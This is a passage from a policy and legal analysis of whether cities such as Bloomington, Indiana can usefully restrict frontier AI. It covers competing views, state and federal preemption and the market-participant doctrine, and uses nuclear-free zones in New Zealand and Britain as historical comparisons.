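The argument about trust applies better to AI. A national moratorium on advanced AI would be costly, and voters might accept it more readily if their own councils had debated and endorsed it. The argument about experiments also applies to some extent to rules on how cities buy and use AI, because officials can observe the results. But cities do not yet meet Ostrom's condition about information and monitoring. *AI Localism in Action* (2025), from a research centre called The GovLab, describes city-level AI rules from Reykjavík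 to Manchester and says that governments rarely monitor local initiatives or share them with one another. To help with this, The GovLab keeps a public repository of such rules.

### The own-powers view

Supporters of this view think a city should concentrate on what it clearly has authority to do: buy software, decide how land is used, run services and prepare for emergencies. The National League of Cities took roughly this position in its 2023 principles.

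The fullest statement of this view is *Local Leadership in the Era of Artificial Intelligence and the Tech Oligarchy* (Ronen 2025), a guide for local elected officials. Hillary Ronen, a former San Francisco supervisor, wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and Local Progress, a network of local officials. She sets aside "the worst tragedies that AI could generate". She calls fears that machines will rule people "theoretical" and says the products already in homes, workplaces and police departments need urgent attention. In her view, local governments are responsible for making sure that the technologies they introduce do more good than harm.

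Ronen gives officials 18 questions to ask before they buy an AI product. Most concern bias, privacy and cost, but a few would also matter for a frontier model: what independent audits exist, who is responsible if the system causes harm, and whether the city can shut it down. The AI Now Institute's *Ban or Restrict Local Government Use of Harmful AI Technologies* is stricter. It advises cities to avoid AI, especially for critical decisions about people's lives, and to guarantee residents the right to opt out and to appeal to a human reviewer wherever an agency uses it.

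City technology officers tend to be friendlier to AI. San José created the GovAI Coalition to help public officials evaluate AI tools and pool their information and market power when they negotiate with large suppliers. Hundreds of cities and counties and some entire states have joined, and the coalition offers them templates for AI policies and incident response. Ronen calls the coalition's intentions "laudable" but no substitute for policymaking and oversight. People who hold this view therefore disagree about whether a city should mainly learn to use AI well or mainly restrict it.

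AI Now's most forceful local advice concerns data centres. After consulting dozens of community groups, Brennan and Finn (2025) set out ways to stop what they call rampant expansion in *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit*. A companion guide from Local Progress (2026) advises officials with the legal authority and political support for a ban to pursue one immediately, since a moratorium only delays development. Where a ban isn't feasible, AI Now suggests weaker protections, such as conditional permits, limits on energy use, noise controls and an end to tax breaks (AI Now Institute, 2026).

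The view has four premises:

6. A city's legal authority is firmer when it buys, builds, zones and provides services than when it regulates AI models.
7. AI companies want enough from cities, whether contracts, land, power or water, to accept conditions, especially if cities act together.
8. The conditions that cities can obtain reduce frontier AI risk and not just local harms.
9. Local preparation limits the damage from an attack or accident, whatever national governments do.

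Premise 8 is the hardest to defend, and many people who hold the view don't try. The AI Now Institute objects to large data centres because they use scarce resources, pollute, raise energy bills and take tax revenue away from other needs. A town could win on all of these points without affecting how safely a company trains its next model. To connect local wins to safer training, someone would have to argue that enough local refusals would slow the growth of computing power, or that cities could demand safety evidence about the models behind the products they buy.

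Premise 9 does not depend on influence over AI companies. A water utility that can run its pumps by hand is better prepared for a cyberattack, whether or not the attacker used AI. The value of such preparation depends on which danger seems most serious. It could help a lot with misuse that resembles existing crime, somewhat with a pandemic, and very little with an AI system that nobody can control.

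Some people who hold the own-powers view also hope to persuade. In a memo for its members, Local Progress (2026) lists building community power and strengthening public participation among the goals of its data-centre work. Local fights that change national politics would support premise 3, even if the councils involved cared only about water.

### The sceptical view

Sceptics make two kinds of claim, that local action on frontier AI achieves nothing and that it does harm. Smith's headline challenged Bloomington to "try enforcing" its ban, and Thomson's statement in WBIW raised the same problem. Steve Volan's doubt in 2023 was that a mere request would influence the state. Taken together, the sceptics' case has seven premises:

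10. A city cannot tell whether someone has broken a ban on advanced AI, or make a distant company comply.
11. When a local restriction does work, the activity moves elsewhere, perhaps to a place with weaker rules.
12. Different rules in thousands of places burden developers without making their models safer.
13. Restrictions, and even symbolic statements, discourage investors and employers.
14. State legislators respond by taking powers away from cities.
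15. Advanced AI is a matter of foreign and security policy, which belongs to the nation.
16. Local gestures use up time, attention and support that more effective measures need.

These objections do not all apply to the same measure. A ban that nobody can enforce will not drive a data centre out of town, so premises 10 and 11 mostly concern different laws. Premises 10, 11 and 12 do not apply to a resolution, because it restricts nobody, but the other objections can still be raised against it.

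A comment on *Why not take the AI fight to the ground* defends premise 11 well. Residents who oppose a data centre because of its noise or water use gain something if it moves away. People who worry about extinction gain nothing from the move, and could lose if the new site is beyond the reach of the laws they hoped to apply. The commenter counts any ban that is not almost global as local. A town that blocks a project could also lose tax revenue and some of its chance to influence how the company operates. The poster replied that people oppose data centres because that is where they have the most power. This may be a good reason to organise around data centres, but it does not address the problem of displacement.

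The patchwork objection (premise 12) is best known from the debate over the proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Supporters of the ban said that varying state rules could stifle innovation and handicap American companies against foreign rivals. Mark Bartholomew, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, called this "a real concern" in an interview with Anzalone (2025), *Proposed 10-year ban on state AI laws would repeat social media mistakes*, but proposed a federal minimum standard that states could add to. He sees states as what Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis called "laboratories of democracy", where experiments show the country what works. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's site, adds that states can act when Congress apparently cannot.

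Those replies are about states and are weaker for cities. Fifty sets of rules are a nuisance that a large developer can manage, but several thousand would be much worse. Cities could avoid most of the problem by adopting identical text, but they would then lose the benefit of experimenting.

John Fernandez, the former Bloomington mayor, was the most direct sceptic on investment grounds. In July 2023, he emailed Rollo to ask him to withdraw the resolution (Rollo and Fernandez, 2023). Rollo replied that it concerned only the existential threat from AGI and that industry leaders had agreed with its position. This only partly addressed Fernandez's concern, which was how the resolution would look to people deciding where to work and invest. They might not read it closely enough to notice how narrow it was.

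State retaliation (premise 14) would hurt cities that had no part in the original measure, just as Indiana's law on plastic bags bound every city, not only Bloomington. A law passed in response to one city's superintelligence ban could also cover purchasing or data centres, which would damage the best tools of the own-powers view.

Premise 15 has a long history in American constitutional scholarship. Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of foreign-relations law, wrote in *Foreign Affairs and the United States Constitution* (1996) that for the purposes of foreign relations the states "do not exist", and cities have only the powers their states give them. The practical argument is that the whole country bears the consequences if one locality offends a foreign government or complicates a negotiation. This argument applies fairly well to advanced AI, since any agreement to limit it would have to include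 China, and a city council has no diplomats or intelligence briefings. The objection is much stronger against a local rule that penalises foreign suppliers than against a resolution like Bloomington's, which left the decision with the national government.

### Can a gesture replace something better?

Premise 16 is the most serious objection to a purely symbolic measure, because such a measure has few other ways to do harm. The simplest version of the objection is that the measure takes up time. When Rollo first announced that he would bring a resolution, The B Square Bulletin's opinion piece *If AI is going to kill us all* doubted that the resolution deserved more than a few extra minutes of the public's time. It asked Rollo not to have the council's attorneys work on it, suggested that a chatbot write it instead, and printed ChatGPT's attempt. This objection is weak against a single evening's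 debate, but stronger against an ordinance that takes months of drafting, amendment and negotiation with the mayor.

More worryingly, local action may make people feel that the problem is under control, the psychological counterpart of Shipan and Volden's pressure valve. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein tested a similar effect in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). In six experiments, people were less likely to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge that enrolled households in green energy by default. The researchers suggested that the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. The effect disappeared when they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

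A council resolution differs from a green-energy nudge because it usually calls for the stronger policy instead of competing with it. The experiments still suggest that a council passing a measure on frontier AI should tell residents plainly that the measure leaves them no safer until a higher government acts. An ordinance is more likely to mislead them than a resolution, since the word "ban" suggests protection.

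A gesture could also backfire if it is ridiculed, as Bloomington's ban was. State legislators who come to associate concern about superintelligence with an unenforceable city law may take the next proposal less seriously, even if it is much better drafted. But mockery also brings attention, and premise 1 requires only that people notice.

### Where the views disagree

The three views lead to different expectations about the same events. The last column of the table lists observations that would count against a particular view, though no single observation would refute it.

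| Question | If the persuasion view is right | If the own-powers view is right | If the sceptical view is right | What would count against a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law leave cities room? | A measure influences others even if it loses in court | Purchasing and land-use rules survive more often than rules on AI models | Higher law displaces most binding measures | Sceptical: a local rule on advanced AI survives a serious challenge |
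| Do local declarations change national policy? | National politicians change position because of them | They have little effect | They have no effect, or delay something better | Persuasion: hundreds of councils act and national policy changes only for other reasons |
| Do cities keep voluntary pledges? | Pledges build wider support even if some cities miss their targets | Cities do best where they control the budget and the assets | Cities announce targets and miss them | Own-powers: cities miss targets even for their own buildings and vehicles |
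| Do local bans last and spread? | Peers copy them, and states follow | They last longest when they govern the city's own departments | Councils repeal them or states override them | Persuasion: local bans make state laws less likely |
| Does purchasing change suppliers? | The publicity matters more than compliance | Suppliers change their products, especially for groups of cities | Suppliers walk away or comply only on paper | Own-powers: large groups of cities set conditions and products stay the same |
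| Can a city influence its university? | A council's position encourages staff and students to press for change | Negotiated agreements work better than orders | The university ignores the city or opposes it | Sceptical: a university changes its research rules after a local campaign |
| Can control of land and power slow frontier AI? | Local refusals become a national political issue | Refusals delay construction or win better terms | Projects move elsewhere | Sceptical: total construction falls, and not only in places with bans |
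| Can a city protect itself? | Planning makes officials better advocates for national rules | Prepared cities suffer less damage | Ordinary emergency planning helps, but a separate AI policy adds little | Own-powers: prepared cities recover no faster than others |

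## Does the law leave cities room to restrict advanced AI?

American law leaves cities fairly free to decide which AI they buy and use, but gives them much less room to restrict what AI companies build or sell. A company can challenge a local AI law in court on several grounds and needs to win on only one. A council resolution avoids nearly all of these challenges because it doesn't require anyone to do anything, and courts let a council express its own views.

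### Authority under home rule

A city needs authority from its state to pass any ordinance. Indiana's Home Rule Act of 1980 grants that authority broadly. *I hear talk of Home Rule*, a state government Q&A page, explains that a city has every power granted by statute, plus all others "necessary or desirable in the conduct of its affairs". The council has to adopt an ordinance to use one of those other powers, so Rollo could not have banned anything by resolution. The act also requires courts to resolve doubts in favour of local power, the opposite of Dillon's rule, and the Indiana Supreme Court confirmed the change in *Kole v. Faultless* (2012).

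Diller (2017), in a legal memo on Indiana, notes that courts apply the presumption only when a local government acts "in the local realm", a limit that matters a lot for AI. Bloomington can say that it is protecting its residents' safety, which is a clearly local purpose. Inside INdiana Business' *Bloomington council approves restrictions on hypothetical artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the ordinance as a preventive public safety measure. But the danger that worries Rollo is no greater in Bloomington than elsewhere, and a judge could conclude that it is a national matter. A preamble about human extinction may help persuade Congress, but it makes the claim of a local purpose harder to defend in court.

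### State preemption and California's SB 53

Even when a city has authority to act, a state law on the same subject can override its ordinance. The leading California case is *Sherwin-Williams v. City of Los Angeles* (1993), over an ordinance requiring shops to keep spray paint out of customers' reach. The California Supreme Court said a local law is invalid if it duplicates or contradicts state law, or enters a field the state has fully occupied. The court upheld the ordinance because the state's own law on spray paint left room for it.

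California's legislators addressed local regulation of frontier AI by statute rather than leaving the question to judges. Section 5(f) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) displaces local laws adopted since January 1, 2025 that are "specifically related to the regulation of frontier developers" in their management of catastrophic risk. The law firm O'Melveny reads this as preempting any local regulation of that subject. Most of the leading companies are in California, so the clause blocks direct local regulation in the cities where it would have had the most effect.

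Several kinds of local measure probably survive:

- A general fire code or zoning rule can apply to a developer's building, because it is not specifically about catastrophic risk.
- A rule for hospitals or banks that use a frontier model regulates the user, and the clause mentions only developers.
- A rule about smaller harms, such as biased hiring software, falls below the statute's threshold for catastrophic risk.
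- A city that chooses its own chatbot is buying something, which a court would probably not treat as regulating the developer.

San Francisco could therefore refuse to buy a model it thought unsafe, but it could not require the developer to write a local safety plan. A ban like Bloomington's would probably fail there too, at least against frontier developers, because its whole purpose is to prevent a catastrophe.

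A charter city, which governs itself under its own charter, has one possible argument that SB 53 does not override its rules. California's constitution protects such cities' control over "municipal affairs". Legislators who want to override that control often declare that a subject is of statewide concern, but SB 53 contains no such declaration. The argument is still unlikely to succeed, because few judges would call a risk of mass casualties a municipal affair.

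SB 53 also leaves cities with little information. Developers report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office and the attorney general may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the statute does not list cities, and it exempts the reports from public-records requests. However, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that could be a city's police or fire department.

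Illinois reached a similar result by a different route. Its constitution lets legislators reserve a power to the state if they say so specifically, and the words "exclusive power" in the state's frontier AI bill meet that requirement.

Indiana has no frontier AI law, but its cities could lose the power to regulate AI without legislators mentioning them. *Ind. Code § 36-1-3-8* denies local governments the power to regulate conduct that a state agency regulates, unless a statute expressly grants it. The livestock farm guidance *State vs. Local Authority for Confined Feeding Operations* applies this rule even to zoning, which cities usually consider their own. If Indiana copied California's reporting rules and had a state agency enforce them, a company could argue that every local rule on the same conduct had lapsed.

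### When a state punishes the city

A city that exceeds its authority usually loses its ordinance and some legal fees, but some states have passed laws with much harsher penalties. *Hyper Preemption* (Georgetown Law Journal, 2018) examines how such laws change the relationship between states and cities. Under a 2016 Arizona statute, for example, a single state legislator can ask the attorney general to investigate a local law, and a city that refuses to repeal an unlawful one can lose its share of state revenue. Florida's law on local gun rules allows personal fines of up to $5,000 on officials and lets the governor remove them from office. The Florida Supreme Court upheld the penalties in 2023.

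Indiana has a milder version, which since 2011 has let people affected by a local gun rule sue the city for damages. California's AI clause is milder still because it voids the local rule without penalizing anyone.

A state that wanted to discourage AI ordinances could copy any of these models. The threat would hurt small cities most, because they can least afford to lose revenue or defend a lawsuit. It would also make it strange for a council to pass a purely symbolic ordinance, since the council would be risking money on a law it never expected to enforce.

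### Federal preemption

Congress can displace local law by saying so in a statute, by regulating a field so thoroughly that no room remains for local rules, or by passing a law that the local rule contradicts or obstructs. In *Hillsborough County v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a Florida county's ordinances requiring tests for people who sold their blood plasma, even though federal rules already covered plasma collection. It said that courts judge local ordinances the same way as state laws, and that health and safety rules stand unless Congress clearly meant to displace them. Cities sometimes lose, as Berkeley did when an appeals court found that a federal law on appliances preempted its ban on gas piping in new buildings.

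No law like that appliance law covers frontier AI yet, and the White House accord is voluntary, so a company has little federal law to invoke against a city.

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 does not displace any law by itself. It told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband money, and asked officials to draft a federal law that would preempt state ones. The draft was not supposed to preempt state laws on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from generally applicable permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchasing and use of AI. These exceptions apply to the draft and don't protect a state law from the task force. Still, they closely match the tools of the own-powers view, so even an administration hostile to local AI rules saw less reason to take those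 tools away.

The House has since produced two more detailed texts. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that the draft would write existing federal AI programmes into law. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* says it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". An AI safety group thought this was a poor trade and said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll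 Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Obernolte followed it on July 23 by introducing the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. Trahan co-sponsored the bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would set uniform standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

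| Federal measure | Effect on other governments' laws | How far it got | Does it cover local law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 2025 | Would have blocked most state and local regulation of AI for ten years | The Senate removed it in July 2025 | Yes; the House text named states and their political subdivisions |
| Executive order of December 2025 | None directly; it prompts lawsuits and a proposal for a federal law | President Trump signed it | It is about state laws, but the government could sue a city on similar grounds |
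| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Would block laws that target AI development, for three years | Discussion draft | It describes state laws; local ones are probably covered too |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Would set uniform national standards for frontier developers | Bill in the House | Its summary mentions state rules; conflicting local ones would be at risk too |

The table uses "probably" because a federal ban on state laws may not clearly cover local ones. Cities use power that states give them, so such a ban would normally apply to them too. But local rules have sometimes survived when a federal law did not mention local governments. In *Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier* (1991), the Supreme Court let a small Wisconsin town keep its pesticide permit rule under a federal law that authorized states to regulate and did not mention local governments. Naming "political subdivisions"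 in the ban, as the 2025 moratorium did, would settle the matter.

The two House texts would affect Bloomington differently. The June draft applies to laws that target development, and Bloomington's ordinance covers distribution and deployment, so a city lawyer could argue that the draft doesn't apply to it. The FRONTIER Act covers deployment as well. A company that had passed a federal audit could then argue that a local ban obstructs the national scheme, and it would have a good chance of winning.

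### Foreign affairs

*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) is usually cited as a warning to cities that want to act on world events. Massachusetts had stopped its agencies from buying from most companies that did business in Burma. Congress then passed its own sanctions, which gave the President discretion over how hard to press Burma's government, and the Supreme Court held unanimously that the state law undermined the federal sanctions. The Court decided the case as ordinary federal preemption, although people often treat it as a case about the foreign affairs power. The broader doctrine comes from *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), which struck down an Oregon inheritance law because it led state judges to pass judgment on communist governments, even though no federal statute conflicted with it. A federal court also struck down Oakland's nuclear-free ordinance, partly because it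 interfered with national defence.

A local AI rule that treats all suppliers alike should pass this test. A ban on Chinese models meant to protest China's government would be more likely to fail than a refusal to put city records on servers the city cannot inspect.

An international agreement could override local bans on advanced AI. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the President's agreements with European governments preempted California's law on Holocaust-era insurance, although the agreements did not mention preemption. A treaty or executive agreement with China on advanced AI might similarly displace local bans, including those passed by councils that had asked for the agreement.

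### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that states and cities may not favour their own businesses. In *Dean Milk v. City of Madison* (1951), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that required milk sold in Madison, Wisconsin, to be pasteurised within five miles of the city's central square. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats local and outside businesses alike fails only if its burden on commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits.

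*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm was, and most of the costs fell on farmers in other states. The Court upheld the law and rejected the argument that a state law is almost always invalid if in practice it controls business elsewhere. An AI developer therefore cannot defeat a local sales rule just by showing that it trains its models in another state.

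A city's rule would still be easier to challenge in court than California's. A company can find out roughly where a customer is, but it may struggle to tell customers in Bloomington from those in the surrounding townships. If the company had to withdraw from half of Indiana to comply, a judge would ask what Bloomington gained. The city would have trouble showing a local benefit if its own resolution said that the danger is global.

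### Free speech

Courts apply the strictest review to laws that target speech because of its message, and usually strike them down. They apply a milder test, from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about burning draft cards, to laws that target conduct and affect speech only incidentally. A law restricting software can fall into either category. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

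Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that it does. A council is more likely to win a free-speech challenge if it restricts what a system may do by itself, such as moving money or running a power plant, than if it bars residents from reading the system's answers, which would look much more like censorship.

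### Cities as customers

Many of these limits are looser when a city spends its own money. Under the market-participant doctrine, courts let a government choose its trading partners when it buys or sells, much as a private business does. In *White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers* (1983), the Supreme Court let Boston reserve half the work on city-funded building projects for its own residents. Boston would have had a much harder time defending the same preference as a regulation of private building sites.

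The doctrine stops protecting a city that uses its purchasing to regulate. Two labour cases mark the line:

- In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. The rule had nothing to do with the quality or price of what the state was buying. The Supreme Court called it a punishment and struck it down, because Congress had already decided how to punish such companies.
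- In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), a Massachusetts agency made contractors on a huge clean-up project accept an agreement with the unions that ruled out strikes. The Court upheld this, because a private owner who wanted the job finished on time might have done the same.

A city buying a chatbot for its emergency call centre can require an independent safety audit of the model, prompt notice of security flaws and a way to shut the system down, because a careful private buyer would want these too. If the city refuses to buy anything, even a word processor, from any company that trains frontier models, its rule resembles Wisconsin's.

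That broader boycott is easier to defend in court now than it would be after Congress acts. Wisconsin lost because its rule interfered with a federal labour statute, and there is no comparable federal statute on frontier AI. If the FRONTIER Act passed, a supplier could argue that the city was adding its own penalty to the federal ones. The doctrine also did not protect Massachusetts's Burma law in *Crosby*, although that law dealt only with purchasing.

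### Bloomington's ordinance under each test

In the statement as WBIW published it, Thomson questioned Bloomington's authority to regulate superintelligence but did not deny that the city has it. Under the law as of early December 2026, most of the legal tests favour the city.

| Test | How it applies to Ordinance 2026-29 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Home rule | The state has not expressly denied this power, but a court might not see the subject as local | Passes, with some doubt |
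| State preemption | Indiana has no frontier AI law and no agency for frontier developers | Passes until the state acts |
| Federal preemption | Congress has no frontier AI statute | Passes; at risk if the FRONTIER Act becomes law |
| Foreign affairs | The ban names no country | Passes |
| Interstate commerce | The ban treats local and outside suppliers alike | Probably passes |
| Free speech | The ban is based on capability, but could stop residents from getting a system's answers | Uncertain |
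| Vagueness | Competent people could disagree about which systems the definition covers | The most likely reason to fail |

The last test is due process. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), a case about an ordinance against noise near schools, the Supreme Court said that a law must let ordinary people know what it forbids and must give officials a standard to apply. If an inspector cannot tell which system is banned, the ordinance therefore has a legal problem as well as a practical one. Courts tolerate more vagueness when a law carries only civil penalties, which helps Bloomington somewhat. Replacing "virtually all cognitive fields" with a list of tests and pass marks would help more.

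Even if the ordinance survived, its penalties would be weak. The Encyclopedia of Indianapolis' *Home Rule* entry puts the maximum fine for breaking an Indiana city's ordinance at $2,500. State law allows up to $7,500 for repeat violations in most cases. A company at SB 53's threshold for large developers, $500 million in annual revenue, takes in $2,500 in under three minutes. The city also cannot jail anyone for breaking an ordinance. The Indiana Code's *Powers specifically withheld* section bars it from setting the rules for lawsuits between private parties, so it could not give residents a new right to sue the developer.

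The ordinance's other remedy was to refer violations to the county prosecutor. But a council cannot create a state crime, so the prosecutor could presumably act only if the company had also broken a state law, and would not need the ordinance to do so. The ban also would not clearly bind Indiana University, a state institution.

A court might not rule on any of this for years. To sue, a company normally has to show that the law harms it or is about to, and nobody sells a superintelligent system. The ordinance could have stayed in force because nobody was in a position to challenge it. That would suit supporters of the persuasion view, who care more about the example than about enforcement, but it would be little evidence that such a ban is lawful.

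### Writing an ordinance that waits

Indiana forbids cities to regulate guns, but in July 2023 the Indianapolis city-county council adopted gun restrictions that take effect only if the state repeals its preemption law or a court strikes it down. The ordinance would ban the sale of assault weapons, raise the minimum age for buying a gun to 21 and end the carrying of handguns without a permit. Indiana allows people to claim damages over local gun rules, but the city has a good defence because nobody has to obey the restrictions until they take effect.

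This design would suit a Californian city better than Bloomington. San Francisco could adopt a ban on superintelligence that would take effect if the legislature repealed section 5(f). Bloomington is not subject to such a clause, so it would need a different trigger, such as a state law authorising cities to act or a federal agency's finding that a superintelligent system exists.

If the city waited, it would not need inspectors now, investors would know that nothing had changed yet, and the council would have a debated text ready if the law moved in its favour. But the city would still have to answer the mayor's questions about enforcement when the ban took effect, perhaps with very little time. A conditional ordinance also protects nobody in the meantime, and is close to a resolution with penalties attached. Rollo loses little by accepting that if his main aim is to influence other governments.

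### Britain, the European Union and China

Local governments outside the United States mostly have less room than American ones. In England, the Localism Act 2011 lets councils do anything that an individual generally may do. That covers buying software and issuing statements, but individuals cannot make laws, so a council that wants to ban something needs a specific power from Parliament. Councils can make byelaws against nuisances, usually with central government's agreement, but superintelligence would be hard to fit into that category. A 1988 statute also restricts councils from rejecting suppliers for certain non-commercial reasons, so an English city could find it harder than an American one to boycott an AI company.

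The EU's AI Act is meant to preserve a single market. According to its opening recital, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the act explicitly authorises them to. Cities are bound by the same limit, and only the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models. Cities can still decide what they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki, for example, publish registers of the algorithms in their public services.

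Chinese cities can make more law on AI than English cities can, though they have used this power mainly to attract the industry. In 2022, Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted AI regulations that promote local companies and include some provisions on ethics and risk. National authorities can annul local rules that conflict with national ones, so a city that banned a model the central government wanted would be unlikely to keep the ban for long.

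## Do local declarations change national policy? Nuclear-free zones

Courts are unlikely to strike down a resolution like Bloomington's, but it achieves something only if people outside the city act on it. Nuclear-free zones are the largest test so far of whether they do. In the early 1980s several hundred councils declared that they wanted no nuclear weapons, and sometimes no nuclear power or waste, inside their boundaries. They had no more authority over missiles and warships than Bloomington has over AI companies in California. Schregel's *Nuclear war and the city* (2015) describes how residents in Britain, New Zealand, West Germany and the United States claimed a say in defence anyway, often by pointing out that their own towns would be targets in a war.

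The persuasion view is right only if the declarations led national governments to do more than they otherwise would have. New Zealand is the best candidate, because its government adopted the policy the councils wanted.

### New Zealand

In 1980 two campaigners, George Armstrong and Andrew Beyer, set out to make New Zealand nuclear-free one local zone at a time. People declared their homes, workplaces and churches nuclear-free, put up a sticker, registered with the organisers and lobbied their councillors. Devonport, the part of Auckland where the navy has its base, became the first council zone in March 1981. By 1984 there were 86 local zones covering 61% of New Zealanders, according to the Disarmament and Security Centre's *Nuclear Free Zones Campaign*, the campaigners' own account. A government history page, NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*, counts only "nearly 40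 towns and boroughs" at the end of that year. That count may leave out the cities, counties and harbour boards that also made declarations.

In June 1984 Marilyn Waring, an MP in the governing National Party, announced support for an opposition bill to make New Zealand nuclear-free. The government had a majority of one, and the prime minister, Robert Muldoon, called an early election. Three of the four main parties campaigned on anti-nuclear policies, and David Lange's Labour Party won. Lange's government barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. In February 1985 it turned away the USS Buchanan, an American destroyer, because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that its ships carried nuclear weapons. The United States responded by withdrawing its security guarantee to New Zealand under ANZUS, the two countries' alliance with Australia. Parliament put the ban into law in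 1987.

The persuasion view predicts this order of events, but Labour's policy was older than the zones. According to the national encyclopedia Te Ara, the Labour government that took office in 1972 protested against French nuclear tests in the Pacific and did not invite nuclear-propelled American ships. In 1973 it sent two navy frigates into the French test area. In the 1984 campaign, according to Papers Past's *Labour pledges N-free zone, A.N.Z.U.S. renegotiation*, Lange argued that the alliance had worked well before nuclear ships began visiting in 1976. To that extent, the ban restored an earlier Labour practice.

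Party members also held Lange to the nuclear-free policy. In March 1983 he wanted Labour to consider admitting ships that were nuclear-powered but not nuclear-armed. A regional party conference in Wellington "roundly rejected" the idea the next month, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, *Mr Lange denies about-turn* (1983). Some of those delegates had probably worked on local zones as well, so the effect of party politics is hard to separate from that of the zones. The effect of national campaigning is also hard to separate. *Taking a nuclear-free policy to the world*, from New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT), mentions more than 300 peace groups pushing for the policy from the early 1980s, and many of them would have lobbied councils and MPs at the same time.

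In the most careful study of the decision, the political scientist Amy Catalinac concluded that public pressure played a small role. She interviewed 22 people involved in the dispute and analysed parliamentary debates from 1976 to 1984. Pearls and Irritations' *How and why New Zealand withdrew or was forced from ANZUS* reprints her conclusions. She found that the government mainly wanted a more independent foreign policy, and that more New Zealanders favoured staying in ANZUS than favoured banning nuclear ships. A government that simply followed opinion would have tried harder to keep the alliance. But Catalinac also thought that the protest movement led people to connect nuclear ships with independence, and the zones were a large part of that movement.

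Many Australian councils declared themselves nuclear-free, Fremantle as early as 1980, and Labor governed nationally from 1983, but Australia kept admitting American warships. Local declarations and a sympathetic party in power were evidently not enough to keep them out. Catalinac tentatively suggests that New Zealand acted differently because its people felt less threatened, and so had less to lose by annoying their ally.

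National policy also had some influence on local declarations. Dunedin's council declared its zone in December 1986, almost two years after the Buchanan affair, and brought the total to 104 zones covering 72% of the population, according to Papers Past's *Increase in nuclear weapon-free zones*. By then a declaration only endorsed what the government was already doing.

Stone (2005) began *Rebelling by any means possible*, a history thesis on the New Zealand zones, doubting that a council could stand up to a nuclear-armed state. Stone came to think that the declarations mattered less than the campaigns for them, which campaigners expected to educate the public and strengthen the peace movement. That seems about right. The zones probably made it harder for Labour to drop its anti-nuclear policy and easier to withstand the American reaction. Nobody has shown that Labour would have let the USS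 Buchanan into port without them.

### Britain and Hard Rock

Manchester City Council declared Britain's first nuclear-free zone in 1980. It called on the government not to make or station nuclear weapons within the city, and sent the text to other councils, asking them to do the same. Arnold traces the idea's spread in a doctoral thesis on British civil defence that draws on Home Office files. Seven councils had copied Manchester by February 1981. After local elections that May, the total was 60, including the Greater London Council, which governed nearly seven million people. All the Welsh counties had joined by 1982, and there were 155 zones when new civil-defence regulations passed in 1983.

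Ministers dismissed the declarations. Kenneth Clarke, then a transport minister, told Parliament that the phrase "nuclear-free zone" had "no legal meaning or practical effect". Lord Elton compared a nuclear-free council to a bald man who writes "rain-free zone" on his head and expects to stay dry.

But a 1948 act gave councils one duty in a nuclear war. They had to plan civil defence, which meant control centres, emergency staff and arrangements for survivors. The government needed them for Hard Rock, an exercise planned for autumn 1982 and the biggest of its kind since the 1960s. In October 1981, only four county councils had refused to take part, according to Hansard (1981), the official record of Parliament. By July 1982, 20 of the 54 county-level authorities had refused and seven more would do only part of the exercise. Hansard's *Operation Hard Rock* names 19 of the 20, mostly in Wales,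 the Midlands and the industrial north of England. The twentieth is presumably the Greater London Council.

The home secretary, William Whitelaw, told Parliament on July 14, 1982 that the Hard Rock exercise would not go ahead as planned, and it never took place. He said publicly that he was "not satisfied with the state of local planning" (Hansard, 1982). Arnold found a private letter from June in which Whitelaw warned the defence secretary that planning was behind "in wide areas of the country" and that the exercise would probably fail badly enough to discredit home defence. He judged that holding it would now do more political damage than postponing it.

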